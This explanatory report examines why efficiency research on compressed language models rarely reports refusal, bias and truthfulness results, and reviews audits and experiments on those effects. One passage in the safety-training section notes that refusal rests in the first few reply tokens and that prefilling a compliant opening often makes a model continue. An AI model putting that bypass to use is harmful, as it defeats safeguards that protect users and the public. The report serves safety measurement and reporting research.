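# Why machine-learning efficiency research rarely reports safety metrics, and how reporting norms could change

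## Efficiency methods, safety measures and the reporting gap

Efficiency research in machine learning aims to reduce the memory, time, energy or money needed to train or run a model. Much of it concerns compression, which turns a finished model into a smaller or faster one that behaves as much like the original as possible. *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship* (Ferrara, 2026) observes that almost all widely used large language models now run in compressed form, and that the compressed versions inherit the safety evaluations of the originals and are rarely rechecked.

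Researchers who propose a new compression method typically report how well the smaller model predicts text, how many quiz questions it gets right, and how much memory or time it saves. They seldom report whether it still refuses harmful requests, avoids stereotypes or answers truthfully, and this omission is the reporting gap.

### How engineers make a model cheaper

A language model consists mostly of weights, the numbers that training has adjusted so that the model can predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Quantization stores these numbers in fewer bits. At 4 bits, software rounds each weight to one of sixteen values. For a model with 7 billion weights the saving is easy to work out:

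- at 16 bits (2 bytes) per weight, 7 billion × 2 bytes = 14 gigabytes
- at 4 bits (half a byte) per weight, 7 billion × 0.5 bytes = 3.5 gigabytes

The smaller file fits comfortably on an ordinary laptop. Real files are slightly larger because each small group of weights also needs a stored scale. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) compared 4-bit formats that actually used 4.25 to 5 bits per weight, which would make this model's file 3.7 to 4.4 gigabytes.

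Pruning removes weights, or larger parts such as whole layers, that score low on some measure of importance. Distillation trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one.

Other methods reduce the computation or memory a model uses while it runs. As a model generates text, it stores a record of the earlier tokens, called the key-value cache, so that it doesn't have to reprocess them for each new token. *KVSculpt* (2026) puts the size of this cache at tens of gigabytes for a single sequence. Engineers shrink it by storing each entry in fewer bits or by keeping fewer entries. They also shorten the step-by-step reasoning that many models write before they answer. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) lists several ways to do this, including retraining the model with a reward for brevity and putting a token budget in the prompt.

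The original, uncompressed model is the baseline for any comparison. A build is one compressed version of that model, defined by its compression method, bit width and software. Two 4-bit versions made with different tools therefore count as two builds.

### What safety training does, and how researchers test it

After pre-training, a model has only learned to continue text, so it will continue a harmful request much as it would any other. Developers then fine-tune it on example conversations in which the assistant declines such requests. They commonly add reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare replies and training shifts the model's weights toward the kind they prefer. The model learns to tend to open its replies to harmful requests with something like "I can't help with that". Earlier work that Kaya draws on found that this tendency sits mainly in the first few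 tokens of the reply and depends on a single direction in the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes a text. If someone writes the start of a compliant reply for the model, it will often continue from there.

Refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that a model declines. To measure it, researchers send the model a fixed list of such requests, such as the 520 prompts in AdvBench, and label each reply, usually with a second language model as the judge. Some report the attack success rate instead, which is the share of prompts that draw an unsafe reply. The labels are imperfect. Kaya's judge matched human labels on 78 to 90 percent of replies, depending on the model.

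A model that declined every request would have a perfect refusal rate, so that rate needs to be reported together with over-refusal, the share of harmless requests that a model declines. Tests for over-refusal usually use harmless prompts that sound alarming, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. *Silent Alarm* (2026) notes that superficially harmful wording can be enough to trigger a refusal.

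BBQ, a standard bias test, checks whether a model relies on stereotypes. Some of its questions don't give enough information to determine the answer. One might describe an older and a younger person at a help desk and then ask which of them is bad with computers. The right answer is "unknown". *Beyond Perplexity* (Xu, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) calculates its bias score for such questions as the share on which the model picks the stereotyped answer. It measures truthfulness with TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions about popular misconceptions, by how often a model avoids repeating them.

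### Why perplexity can survive when refusal does not

The main yardstick in compression research is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts a text. If the model gave probability p₁ to the first token that actually came, p₂ to the second, and so on up to the last of N tokens, then

perplexity = exp( −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N )

A perplexity of 8 means the model was, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens, so lower is better. The test text usually comes from Wikipedia or web pages. The average doesn't include how a chat model begins its reply to a request for a poison recipe.

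The compression step itself has the same blind spot. Take GPTQ, the quantization method that Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues (2022), in *GPTQ*, introduced, and which let a model with 175 billion weights run on one graphics processor in place of five. It works through the model layer by layer. For a layer with weights W and inputs X, it searches for rounded weights Ŵ that make

‖WX − ŴX‖²

as small as possible. In words, the rounded layer should give nearly the same output as the original layer on the inputs X.

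The result then depends on X, which comes from calibration data, a small text sample that engineers run through the model. Frantar and colleagues used 128 random excerpts from web pages, each 2,048 tokens long, or about 262,000 tokens in total. Such a sample would include a harmful request followed by a refusal only by chance. An error that matters almost only for harmful requests therefore adds next to nothing to the sum that the method minimises, so the search does nothing to avoid it.

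Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, call this an objective mismatch because the error that the method minimises does not measure the behaviour that safety training instilled. Ferrara makes the same point about bias, arguing that engineers choose calibration data to preserve capability and that this data contains no information about fairness.

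This argument suggests that refusal can disappear without anyone noticing, but it doesn't show that it will. If the rounding error is small enough, the model keeps all its behavior, including refusal. Calibration data also can't fully explain the loss of refusal, because some methods use none. Xu and colleagues list two, an 8-bit quantizer and the pruning method that deletes the smallest weights. Experiments are needed to measure how often refusal falls while quality holds, though Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, did find builds where this happened.

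### The missing columns

The table below shows invented numbers for an imaginary 7-billion-parameter chat model, but the filled columns follow the layout of a typical quantization paper.

| Version | Memory (GB) | Tokens per second | Perplexity | Mean quiz accuracy (%) | Refusal rate | Over-refusal | Bias score | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, 16-bit | 14.0 | 40 | 7.2 | 68.0 | missing | missing | missing | missing |
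| Older method, 4-bit | 3.9 | 110 | 8.3 | 64.6 | missing | missing | missing | missing |
| New method, 4-bit | 3.9 | 110 | 7.5 | 67.4 | missing | missing | missing | missing |

A reader can see that the new method beats the older one and is 0.6 points less accurate than the baseline. A real paper would omit the four columns on the right, so its printed numbers would be the same even if the refusal rate had fallen from 95 percent to 70.

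The filled columns match what recent papers report. *PT²-LLM* (2025), *RUQuant* (2026) and *Scale Sensitivity in Low-Bit Post-Training Quantization* (2026) all measure perplexity on WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles, and C4, a set of web pages, as well as accuracy on a few question sets. All three calibrate on 128 sequences of 2,048 tokens, the same setup as in 2022.

Some papers run a safety test but report the results only in an appendix. *Fractional Power-of-Two Quantization for Efficient and Effective Multiplier-Free LLM Inference* (Wee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports only perplexity and the mean of nine accuracy tests in its main table, across seven models and three bit widths. It defines "near-lossless" by limits on perplexity and accuracy alone. An appendix gives results on the AdvBench prompts. On an 8-billion-weight Llama model, the share of unsafe replies rose from 3.85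 percent at baseline to 6.03 percent with the new method, or from 20 to about 31 of 520 prompts. This is a small safety regression (a worsening on a safety measure relative to the baseline), and results varied by about a point between repeated runs. A conventional 4-bit build of the same model showed no such rise (3.72 percent).

The example's lead author and several co-authors also wrote the 2025 paper on the objective mismatch, which reports a safety score beside perplexity and accuracy in its main table. So neither lack of awareness nor the layout of a results table can explain the difference. The concern is not new either. In the ethics statement of the GPTQ paper, Frantar and colleagues wrote that the effect of compression on "secondary measures", particularly bias, deserved a thorough study.

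### Churn and net change

Reporting a refusal rate would close only part of the gap, because changes in opposite directions cancel. Suppose a baseline model refuses 90 of 100 harmful prompts. If a build of that model complies with 8 prompts the baseline refused and refuses 7 the baseline answered, it refuses 90 − 8 + 7 = 89 prompts, only one fewer than the baseline, even though its behavior changed on 15.

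The net change is a loss of 1 point. Churn, the share of items whose outcome changed in either direction, is (8 + 7) / 100, or 15 percent.

Net change measures whether the build refuses less often overall, and here it barely does. Churn measures how often the build and the baseline differ on individual prompts, and the build now answers eight requests that the baseline refused. The direction of the changes also matters. If 14 had been from refusing to answering and only one the reverse, churn would still be 15 percent, but the refusal rate would have dropped by 13 points, and chance alone would produce a split that uneven only about once in a thousand tries.

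Cancellation on this scale happens in practice. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) found that compressed models mostly stayed within 2 percent of the baseline's accuracy, although 5 percent or more of the answers could change. It calls these changed answers "flips". In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) compared two 4-bit builds of one model on 1,000 mathematics questions. From one build to the other, 9.12 percent of answers went from right to wrong and 8.54 percent from wrong to right, so a results table would show a difference of only 0.58 percentage points.

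Those figures concern accuracy. For refusal, Kaya found that even 8-bit builds, which predict text almost exactly as the baseline does, changed the judged label on 3 to 10 percent of prompts with no clear net change. Churn alone is therefore weak evidence of harm. The same caution applies to counting only flips from refusal to compliance, which *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) tracks for each prompt. In the worked example, that count would be 8, while the net loss is 1.

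### How a conference reviews a paper

Machine-learning researchers publish mainly at conferences, which use peer review to decide which papers to accept. NeurIPS (2026), one of the largest, gave reviewers from 29 May to 25 June to assess their assigned papers. Area chairs, who oversee the reviewing of a group of papers, then wrote a first summary of the reviews. NeurIPS's *Refining the Review Cycle* (2026) introduced that step as a trial, to give authors some guidance before they replied to their reviewers. After the replies and a discussion, the area chair weighs the reviews and decides whether to accept the paper. ACL Rolling Review, a system shared by language-processing conferences, works similarly. Its *ARR Area Chair Guidelines* (2024) call for three reviews and one summary review per paper, with an ethics review where appropriate.

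Authors submit a reporting checklist, a form with questions about their paper, along with the paper itself. The NeurIPS checklist covers reproducibility, transparency, research ethics and societal impact. It goes at the end of the paper's file, and the organisers reject submissions without it before review. Under the rules in the NeurIPS (2026) paper template, neither the checklist nor the technical appendices count toward the page limit. Lack of space might therefore explain why a safety table is in an appendix, but not why a paper has no safety table at all. Authors would see a checklist question about safety tests before reviewers see the paper, perhaps early enough to run the tests.

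Whether such a question is worth adding depends on several kinds of evidence. An invented table and one real appendix can't establish that the omission is common, so someone has to count the papers that leave out safety metrics. Even if the omission is common, it might be harmless, since compressed models may refuse requests just as their baselines do. Only experiments can show whether the missing results would reveal a difference. The remedy also depends on the cause, because authors who never thought of a safety test need something different from those who thought of one but expected no credit from reviewers. It also matters whether reporting rules change what researchers measure or only what they write on the form.

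## Audits of what efficiency papers report

No one appears to have published a count of how many efficiency papers report a refusal rate, a bias score or a truthfulness score. The closest thing to such a count dates from 2021 and covers only fairness. Existing audits mostly examine whether efficiency papers measure accuracy well. The papers often don't, and safety scores added to the same tables could have the same faults.

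### Eighty-one pruning papers

Blalock, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues (2020), in *What is the State of Neural Network Pruning?*, gathered results from 81 pruning papers, all but two from 2010 or later. They wanted to know which method keeps the most accuracy for a given reduction in size or computation, but couldn't determine this from the published results. The papers used 49 datasets and 132 network architectures. The most common pairing, the image classifier VGG-16 tested on the ImageNet photo collection, appeared in only 22 papers. More than a quarter of the papers compared their method with no earlier pruning method, and about another quarter compared it with just one.

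The efficiency figures were no easier to compare. Most authors gave the number of multiplications and additions per image, the fraction of weights removed, or both, which are only loose guides to real speed or memory use. Many stated how far accuracy fell without giving the baseline's accuracy. Nearly all reported quality as the share of images the network labelled correctly. *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models* (2020) also noted that discussion of compression's drawbacks had centered overwhelmingly on overall accuracy.

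Inconsistent set-ups can make an old method look worse than it is. In *Why is the State of Neural Network Pruning so Confusing?*, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2023) took a simple pruning method from 2017 and changed only the retraining afterwards, using a better learning-rate schedule. The pruned network reached 75.24 percent accuracy on ImageNet at a 2.31-fold speedup. It was more accurate than seven of the ten published results from 2018 to 2021 that they compared it with, none of which had a larger speedup. Some of the field's apparent progress therefore probably came from retraining settings rather than better ways of choosing what to prune.

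### Claims that a compressed model is as good as the original

Singh audited a narrower target in August 2026: statements that a compressed language model performs as well as its baseline. The audit plan, fixed in advance, named three places to look:

- papers that introduce a compression method
- official model cards and company posts for compressed models
- documentation and blogs from makers of the software that runs models

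A source qualified if it stated, in prose or a table caption, that benchmark quality was equal or negligibly different. This gave 17 claims: seven from method papers, seven from model cards or company posts, and three from software documentation. A full reading showed that one supposed quotation had come from a table cell, which left 16 claims.

None of the 16 sources states an equivalence margin, the largest difference that would still count as "the same", before giving its result. Ten claim equivalence only in words such as "negligible" or "matches". The other six report a measured number, such as the percentage of the baseline's score that the build recovered, but a reader can't tell from it what result would have counted as a failure. Singh searched the full texts for any stated tolerance, and the closest was a vendor's remark that "users might have different tolerances on accuracy impact".

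None of the 16 releases item-level answers for the tasks its claim is about. Three model cards from Red Hat AI, a publisher of compressed models, link to item-level answers for some test suites, but not for the suite behind the claim. Readers outside the company can therefore see the two average scores but can't calculate churn. The missing files would take up only a few megabytes for a benchmark of a few thousand questions.

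Five claims could not go through the numerical part of the audit, four of them because their sources report too little. The paper on the 8-bit method LLM.int8() and a Meta post on quantized Llama models show their main evidence only as a chart, with no numbers to extract. Two documents from vLLM, a program for running models, give no baseline result. The fifth claim, from the paper on the 4-bit method AWQ, concerns image captions, which receive graded scores, and Singh's method handles only answers that are right or wrong.

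Ten of the other 11 had tested enough items to support a claim at a margin of 2 percentage points, which Singh chose because no source had set its own. The GPTQ paper tested 1,838 items but needed an estimated 2,010. That shortfall is uncertain because the estimate depends on churn, which the paper doesn't report. Singh assumed a value based on other models, and 345 of the 792 comparisons behind it had churn low enough to reverse the result.

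The audit is therefore much better evidence of missing information than of undersized tests, and Singh doesn't call any claim false. Singh withdrew an earlier count of four claims with undersized tests after deciding that it wrongly used each source's measured difference as its margin. The only human reader reconciled two passes by a language model. The 16 sources came from three chosen places and can't establish a rate for the whole field. The audit covered only accuracy and did not record whether the sources tested refusal, bias or truthfulness.

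### What equal scores conceal

Singh also assembled an "atlas" of 1,707 comparisons from public evaluation files to see how much behavior an average score can hide. Each one compares a compressed model with its baseline, item by item, on a single task, and the models range from 1.3 billion to 405 billion weights. The median churn was 12 percent, about five times the median net change of 2.2 percentage points.

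The comparisons come from an archive of builds that volunteers made from 2023-era models and submitted to a public leaderboard, and from Red Hat's evaluation of its own Llama 3.1 builds.

| | Volunteers' builds | Red Hat's builds |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 1,398 | 309 |
| Median churn | 13.7% | 4.8% |
| Median net change | 2.6 points | 0.9 points |
| Shown to be equivalent within 2 points | 4.9% | 17.2% |
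| Shown to differ from the baseline | 26.5% | 6.1% |
| Neither shown | 69.2% | 77.7% |

(A few comparisons met both tests, because a difference can be real and still smaller than 2 points.)

The newer builds changed about a third as many answers as the older ones, so compression has become less disruptive. But churn was about five times the net change in both groups, and most evaluations were too small to establish either equivalence or a difference.

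The build and the baseline had exactly the same accuracy in 145 comparisons, but in 128 of those they got different items right. The most extreme case was a set of 198 school geography questions. The compressed model got 34 wrong that the baseline had answered correctly and 34 right that the baseline had missed, so a results table would correctly show no change in accuracy.

In 36 candidate pairs of leaderboard runs, the two runs had no test items in common, so the difference in score partly reflected different questions. Singh excluded these pairs.

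The atlas covers builds that people chose to submit or evaluate, so it describes the public record, not the average effect of quantization. None of its eleven benchmark families tests refusal, bias or truthfulness.

### A ranking that changed with the calibration sample

A paper proposing a new compression method usually needs to show that the method beats an older one. Singh tested how stable such a ranking is by comparing 4-bit GPTQ with 4-bit AWQ, which uses the model's activations to find the weights that most need protecting. The experiment covered four models of 1.5 to 8 billion weights and two tests, the general-knowledge quiz MMLU and the school mathematics set GSM8K. For each of the eight combinations of model and test, Singh built both versions five times. In each round, both methods received the same 128 excerpts, drawn at random from one collection of web pages, and only the draw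 changed between rounds.

In five of the eight combinations, which method scored higher depended on the draw. On MMLU with the 8-billion-weight Llama model, the two methods' average scores differed by 1.7 points, while GPTQ's score varied by 4.0 points across draws. An author who ran each method once could have published either ranking in good faith.

MMLU gives firmer evidence than GSM8K. Singh used only 1,000 GSM8K questions, and in three of the four GSM8K combinations the average gap between the methods was too small to distinguish from measurement noise. On MMLU, the ranking reversed in two of the four combinations. Averaging over five draws helped. In three of the five combinations with a reversal, the average ranking held in more than 95 percent of simulated repeats.

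Scoring choices can affect results more than compression does. In a side experiment on one uncompressed model, changing only the rule for extracting the final answer from the model's text raised its GSM8K accuracy from 23.2 to 56.6 percent. Refusal rates also depend on the judge, so a safety figure reported without the judge and its settings would be hard to compare with others. Singh's experiment didn't test refusal, so it can't show whether refusal also shifts with the calibration draw.

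### The tests behind seven method papers

Singh also recorded which tests seven well-known compression papers use to support their claim that compression preserved quality. Singh chose the papers because they make this claim, so they are not a random sample. The table lists only the evidence for that claim, not every experiment in each paper.

| Method | Type | Test behind the claim | Items | Enough for a 2-point margin? |
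|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTQ | quantization | PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 1,838 | depends on assumed churn |
| LLM.int8() | quantization | several, shown as a chart | not stated | can't be assessed |
| SmoothQuant | quantization | several | 18,300 | yes |
| AWQ | quantization | image captioning | graded scores | outside the method |
| SqueezeLLM | quantization | MMLU | 14,042 | yes |
| SparseGPT | pruning | several | 12,410 | yes |
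| Wanda | pruning | several | 18,904 | yes |

The three tests named in the table all measure capability. The entries marked "several" don't identify their tests, so the table can't show whether those papers include a safety measure.

Of the recent method papers described in the previous section, only the one designed to protect safety has a safety score in its main table. Those papers are illustrations, so they also can't be used to estimate what percentage of efficiency papers report safety metrics.

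Some authors had a good reason to leave out refusal rates. *LLMCBench* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2024) reports that the SmoothQuant paper used the models OPT, BLOOM and GLM, and that the later OmniQuant paper used LLaMA. These models have had no safety training, so a refusal rate would have meant little. That reason doesn't justify leaving out bias or truthfulness. Xu and colleagues ran their safety evaluation on raw language models as well as on fine-tuned ones.

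The excuse also does not apply when the models tested include chat models. *LLMCBench* compressed two chat models, Vicuna and ChatGLM, as part of a check on whether methods work across model families. In that check, it measured only perplexity on Wikipedia text.

### How often safety measures appear

Yang and colleagues built *LLMCBench* to compare compression methods on equal terms, and wrote that existing comparisons left out trustworthiness. The benchmark's own trustworthiness score combines only TruthfulQA and AdvGLUE, which uses sentences altered to mislead a model, and includes no refusal test.

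The scoring formula can also hide a loss. For each test it divides the compressed model's accuracy by the original's, and it then takes the quadratic mean of the two ratios. Suppose a build improved on AdvGLUE by 10 percent and lost 12 percent of its accuracy on TruthfulQA:

√((1.10² + 0.88²) / 2) ≈ 0.996

The damaged model would score 99.6 out of 100, almost the same as an undamaged one. Ratios to the baseline also make badly damaged models look better than they are. A pruned Llama 2 model scored 24.15 percent on MMLU, slightly below the 25 percent expected from guessing among four options. Because the original model scored only 40.52 percent, the pruned model still counted as keeping about 60 percent of its ability.

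Two other teams describe the literature similarly. The slides for *Compressing LLMs*, a 2024 benchmark study, say that most compression papers, if not all, report perplexity. In *UniComp*, von Rad, Cao and Geiger (2026) write that much of the work still relies on perplexity and on knowledge quizzes such as MMLU. Neither team counted papers, nor did Yang and colleagues, and all three were introducing a benchmark to fill the gap they described, which gave them a reason to stress it.

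*UniComp* goes much further than *LLMCBench*, with 30 datasets on safety, fairness, privacy and related topics. However, its scores for 4-bit GPTQ and AWQ builds of Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU and two other benchmarks match, to the second decimal, those *LLMCBench* reported for 8-bit builds of the older Llama-3-8B. The scores for the baseline and several pruned versions also match. Separate runs on different models are unlikely to agree so exactly, so the near-perfect scores *UniComp* reports for 4-bit Llama may describe 8-bit builds of another model. Item-level answers would show whether they do.

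The nearest thing to a count comes from *Square One Bias in NLP* (Ruder, Vulić and Søgaard, 2022). Ruder and colleagues read all 461 papers presented as talks at ACL 2021, a leading language-processing conference, and marked which ones made a measurable contribution to efficiency, fairness, interpretability or coverage of several languages. About 82 papers (17.8 percent) contributed on efficiency and 29 (6.3 percent) on fairness. Twenty-two papers combined efficiency with another of the four topics, but in 17 of them the other topic was language coverage. Only one paper covered three topics, a study of gender bias in machine translation systems tuned for speed. At most six of the 82 efficiency papers can therefore have contributed on fairness too.

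ACL had no session devoted to efficiency that year, so Ruder and colleagues also reviewed the 20 talks in the efficiency session of EMNLP 2021, a sister conference. None combined efficiency with fairness. One dealt with privacy and another with robustness, meaning how well a model performs on unusual or altered input.

These figures support the claim that efficiency papers seldom measured bias in 2021. The study did not track refusal. It also used a broad definition of efficiency, which covered any paper that analysed memory, speed or computational complexity.

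Separate safety studies have since become more common. In 2024, Xu and colleagues could point to only a few earlier attempts to test the safety of compressed language models. By November 2026, *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* cited a range of them, with mixed results, and noted that safety had drawn the most attention. Whether the papers that propose new methods have adopted these tests remains poorly documented.

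Recent reviews of efficiency research don't fill that gap. Masthan Ali, Danish and colleagues (2026) reviewed 123 studies for *Towards Energy-Efficient Large Language Model Inference* and recorded ten facts about each, including the energy saved and any trade-off with accuracy or speed. None of the ten concerns safety, and the review excludes wider social effects from its scope. It mentions one technique that lowered a model's hallucination rate (how often it makes things up), so some of the 123 studies may contain safety-related results that nobody has tallied.

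A proper count would be a modest project. Someone could take every efficiency paper from one conference, note whether the tested models had safety training, and record any refusal, bias or truthfulness results and whether they appear in the main text or an appendix. Agreeing on what counts as an efficiency paper may be harder. When three of the reviewers on the energy project first sorted the same 100 papers, their agreement was 0.378 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, partly because they interpreted terms such as "efficient serving" differently. After they tightened the definitions, their agreement on another 100 papers rose to 0.825.

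## Experiments on bias in compressed models, and whether reporting followed

By the end of 2020, two teams had already shown that pruning could shift errors onto particular groups or classes while barely changing overall accuracy, and one had asked developers of pruning methods to test for this. Six years is long enough to see whether such evidence changes what method papers report, though the evidence has also become more mixed since then.

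### Blond hair in celebrity photographs

The best-known early experiment is in *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, by Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues. They trained an image classifier, ResNet-18, to tell whether a person has blond hair, using CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with 40 yes-or-no labels per face. Blond women make up 14 percent of the training images and blond men only 0.85 percent.

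The team removed 30 to 99 percent of the weights during training, at six levels, and trained 30 models at each level to average out random differences between runs. Accuracy was 94.73 percent for the baseline, 94.07 percent with 90 percent of the weights removed, and 93.39 percent with 95 percent removed. Two kinds of 8-bit quantization each gave 94.65 percent.

For the models with 95 percent of their weights removed, the paper gives baseline error rates and the relative change in each. Multiplying the two gives the last column below. A false positive is a person without blond hair whom the model labels blond, and a false negative is a blond person whom it labels not blond.

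| Group and error | Baseline | Relative change | Implied rate after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, all errors | 5.30% | +24.6% | 6.6% |
| Men, false positives | 0.93% | +49.5% | 1.4% |
| Women, false positives | 4.12% | +6.3% | 4.4% |
| Men, false negatives | 62.65% | +8.4% | 67.9% |
| Women, false negatives | 19.09% | +40.3% | 26.8% |
| Young people, all errors | 5.17% | +20.6% | 6.2% |
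| Older people, all errors | 5.73% | +35.8% | 7.8% |

Hooker and colleagues stress the false positives, which rose by half for men and hardly at all for women. The absolute change was small, however. Out of 1,000 men without blond hair, the model mislabelled about 9 before pruning and 14 after, compared with 41 and 44 for women. False negatives rose more for women, with pruned models missing about 8 more of every 100 blond women and 5 more of every 100 blond men, even though blond men are by far the rarer group. Whether pruning hurt men or women more therefore depends on which error one counts. The age result is more robust, because the error rate rose more for older people in both relative and absolute terms.

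Many datasets have no group labels, so the team also proposed a way to find affected images without them. A photograph is a "compression identified exemplar" if the label chosen by most baseline models differs from the label chosen by most compressed models. A second version ranks all the photographs by how much the two sets of models disagree. Suppose 28 of 30 baseline models call a photograph blond, but only 12 of 30 pruned models do. Its disagreement score is |28 − 12| + |2 − 18| = 32, and an auditor would start with the photographs that have the highest scores.

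The first method found 5,057 exemplars when 95 percent of the weights were removed, and just over 400 for each kind of quantization. Rare attributes were over-represented among the exemplars. But even the baseline models labelled only about half of these photographs correctly, so they were already close to guessing on most of them. The method also needs dozens of separately trained models, which makes it impractical for large language models.

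*Prune Responsibly* (Paganini, 2020) tested whether the pattern held more widely, using 120,906 image classifiers pruned in seven ways and trained on eight datasets of digits, letters, clothing and everyday objects. Paganini fitted a regression that predicted accuracy on each class from the share of weights removed, the class's accuracy before pruning, how common it was in the training data and how visually complex its images were. With the other factors held fixed, rare and complex classes had lower accuracy after pruning. The classes in these datasets were mostly things like the digit 7, not social groups, so the result supports the proposed mechanism more than it measures discrimination.

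One of Paganini's case studies did involve people, using handwritten digits labeled by writer. Pruning away 98.6 percent of a small network's weights cut its accuracy from about 97 to 78 percent, with similar drops for all three groups of writers. For one writer, however, accuracy fell from 100 to 47.7 percent, which even a breakdown by group would not have shown.

### How training changes the result

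Iofinova, Peste and Alistarh (2023), in *Bias in Pruned Vision Models*, also tested ResNet-18 on CelebA and reached a milder conclusion. They could remove 90 percent of the weights (90 percent sparsity) with little added bias. Their main measure was bias amplification, which compares a model's predictions with the true labels. If men make up 60 percent of the people who have some feature but 65 percent of the people to whom the model attributes it, the bias amplification is 0.05. Bias amplification rose slightly between 90 and 95 percent sparsity and more clearly beyond that. Average accuracy was higher at 95 percent sparsity (91.3 percent) than in the unpruned model (90.4 percent).

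Three training choices set this study apart from the 2020 one:

- It ranked the weights of the whole network together and removed the smallest, where the earlier study had pruned each layer separately.
- It trained for longer, with 100 passes through the data for the main models.
- Its main models learned all 40 attributes at once, not just hair color.

Before pruning, jointly trained models amplified bias less than models trained on a single attribute, but extreme pruning removed that advantage. For the attribute "oval face", the amplification linked to sex was 0.04 in the unpruned joint model and 0.15 in the unpruned single-attribute model. Pruning barely changed bias amplification in the single-attribute models. Their unpruned versions already had about as much as the jointly trained models had at 99.5 percent sparsity.

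Iofinova and colleagues compared joint and single training directly, but they only believe that the pruning method and longer training also contributed to their better accuracy. They also measured bias differently, so their work doesn't overturn the earlier numbers. It does show that a result for one pruned model can't be assumed to hold for another with a different training recipe. As a simple partial remedy, they reset each attribute's cut-off so that the model predicted the attribute about as often as it occurred. This nearly eliminated the amplification at sparsities up to 90 percent.

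Text classifiers gave mixed results as well. *Are Compressed Language Models Less Subgroup Robust?* (Gee, Zugarini and Quadrianto, 2024) applied 18 compression settings to BERT, an early language model, and measured accuracy on whichever subgroup did worst. Compression mostly lowered this worst-group accuracy on a logical-inference task and in classifying US Supreme Court opinions. In detecting toxic comments, where the subgroups depended on whether a comment mentioned an identity such as Muslim or female, worst-group accuracy improved for most compressed models. Gee and colleagues suggest that the full model had overfitted the toxic-comment dataset and that compression helped it generalize.

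### Steady totals in language models

For chat models, researchers mostly switched from measuring error rates to measuring stereotypes. Xu and colleagues found that quantization largely preserved the total bias score on BBQ but changed the scores for some categories. In the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, the 8-bit method LLM.int8() raised the bias score for age by 9.4 points and lowered the score for combinations of race and gender by 1.2. The 4-bit method AWQ raised the age score by 10.6 points and lowered the race and gender score by 1.5.

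They also found that automatic toxicity scores can mislead. Toxicity fell to almost zero in some heavily pruned models, but only because the models no longer wrote intelligible English. Compression also preserved an existing gap between dialects. The uncompressed model predicted African American English less well than standard English, and even a model with half its weights removed did better on standard English than the full model did on African American English.

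In a much larger study, *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026) made five quantized builds of each of ten models and compared all 50 with their baselines on 13 bias datasets. After correction for the number of tests, 11.4 percent of the total scores had changed significantly, with no general tendency toward more or less bias. About 2 percent of totals changed significantly under 8-bit quantization, compared with 9 to 13 percent under the 4-bit methods. Larger models were no more stable than smaller ones.

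Individual answers changed much more than the totals. Where the total showed no significant change, 13 to 14 percent of answers flipped on BBQ and on a test of implicit associations, and 21 percent flipped in a set of multi-turn conversations. The 21 percent figure is the weakest because it relies on LLaMA Guard, a model that flags harmful text, to classify each reply. The team found in its own check that LLaMA Guard was unreliable at identifying changes on two of the other open-ended sets. The BBQ figure doesn't need a classifier because the model picks from fixed options.

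The flips came mainly from questions on which the original model was unsure. Those answers changed 10 to 20 percent of the time, while confident ones usually changed less than 2 percent. In the blond-hair experiment, the baseline models were also close to guessing on the exemplars.

Hua and colleagues also report that bias changed by between −14.1 percent for short people and +18.6 percent for men "within the same model". But in their detailed results, the first figure comes from a build of a 14-billion-weight model and the second from a build of a different model with half a billion weights. Across the builds of the larger model, the changes for the same two groups were −10.3 and +7 percent. Bias still changed in opposite directions for the two groups, but the gap was about half as wide as the gap between the first two figures.

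Wu, Semenova and colleagues (2026) also found opposing shifts when they tested 11 quantization and pruning methods on three models in *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*. The groups affected and the direction of the shifts varied with the model and the benchmark.

In the same study, Wu and colleagues sorted factual questions by how well known their subjects were. Compressed models still answered more questions correctly about famous subjects than about obscure ones, but relative to the baseline they had lost more of their knowledge of the famous subjects. This complicates the idea that compression mainly harms whatever is rare, which was the pattern in the image classifiers of 2020.

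### When a pruned model stops answering "unknown"

*Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (Rath and Maliakkal, 2026) reports the largest gap between perplexity and bias in these studies. They asked 12,148 BBQ questions five times each, and the right answer to every question was "unknown". One of their pruning methods was Wanda, which keeps the weights that combine a large value with strong input activations.

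| Model, half its weights removed by Wanda | Change in perplexity | Stereotyped answers before | Stereotyped answers after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | +3.5% | 28.2% | 51.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | +46.5% | 6.5% | 6.5% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | +27.6% | 14.9% | 14.4% |

The Mistral build would pass almost any check based on perplexity, yet it chose the stereotyped answer more than half the time. Guessing among the three options would give 33 percent, so random error alone doesn't explain this. In the other two models, perplexity got much worse but the bias score hardly changed. Perplexity was therefore a poor guide to bias in all three models, though only the Mistral result is alarming.

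The paper's summary also reports that 47 to 59 percent of previously unbiased questions became biased when 70 percent of the weights were removed. By then the models were clearly degraded, with perplexity up by 63 to 657 percent. A question also counted as biased if it drew even one stereotyped answer in five tries. A model guessing independently, with a one-in-three chance of giving the stereotyped answer each time, would give at least one on 1 − (2/3)⁵, or 87 percent, of questions. Much of the 47 to 59 percent could therefore be guesswork. Rath and Maliakkal also found that this kind of pruning, which sets scattered weights to zero, saved no storage or time on the Apple hardware they tested.

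Their companion paper on quantization, *Quantization Undoes Alignment* (2026), tested three models at five precision levels. According to a later summary, the 3-bit versions gave stereotyped answers to 6 to 21 percent of the questions that the original models had answered without bias.

### Open-ended answers, and who judges them

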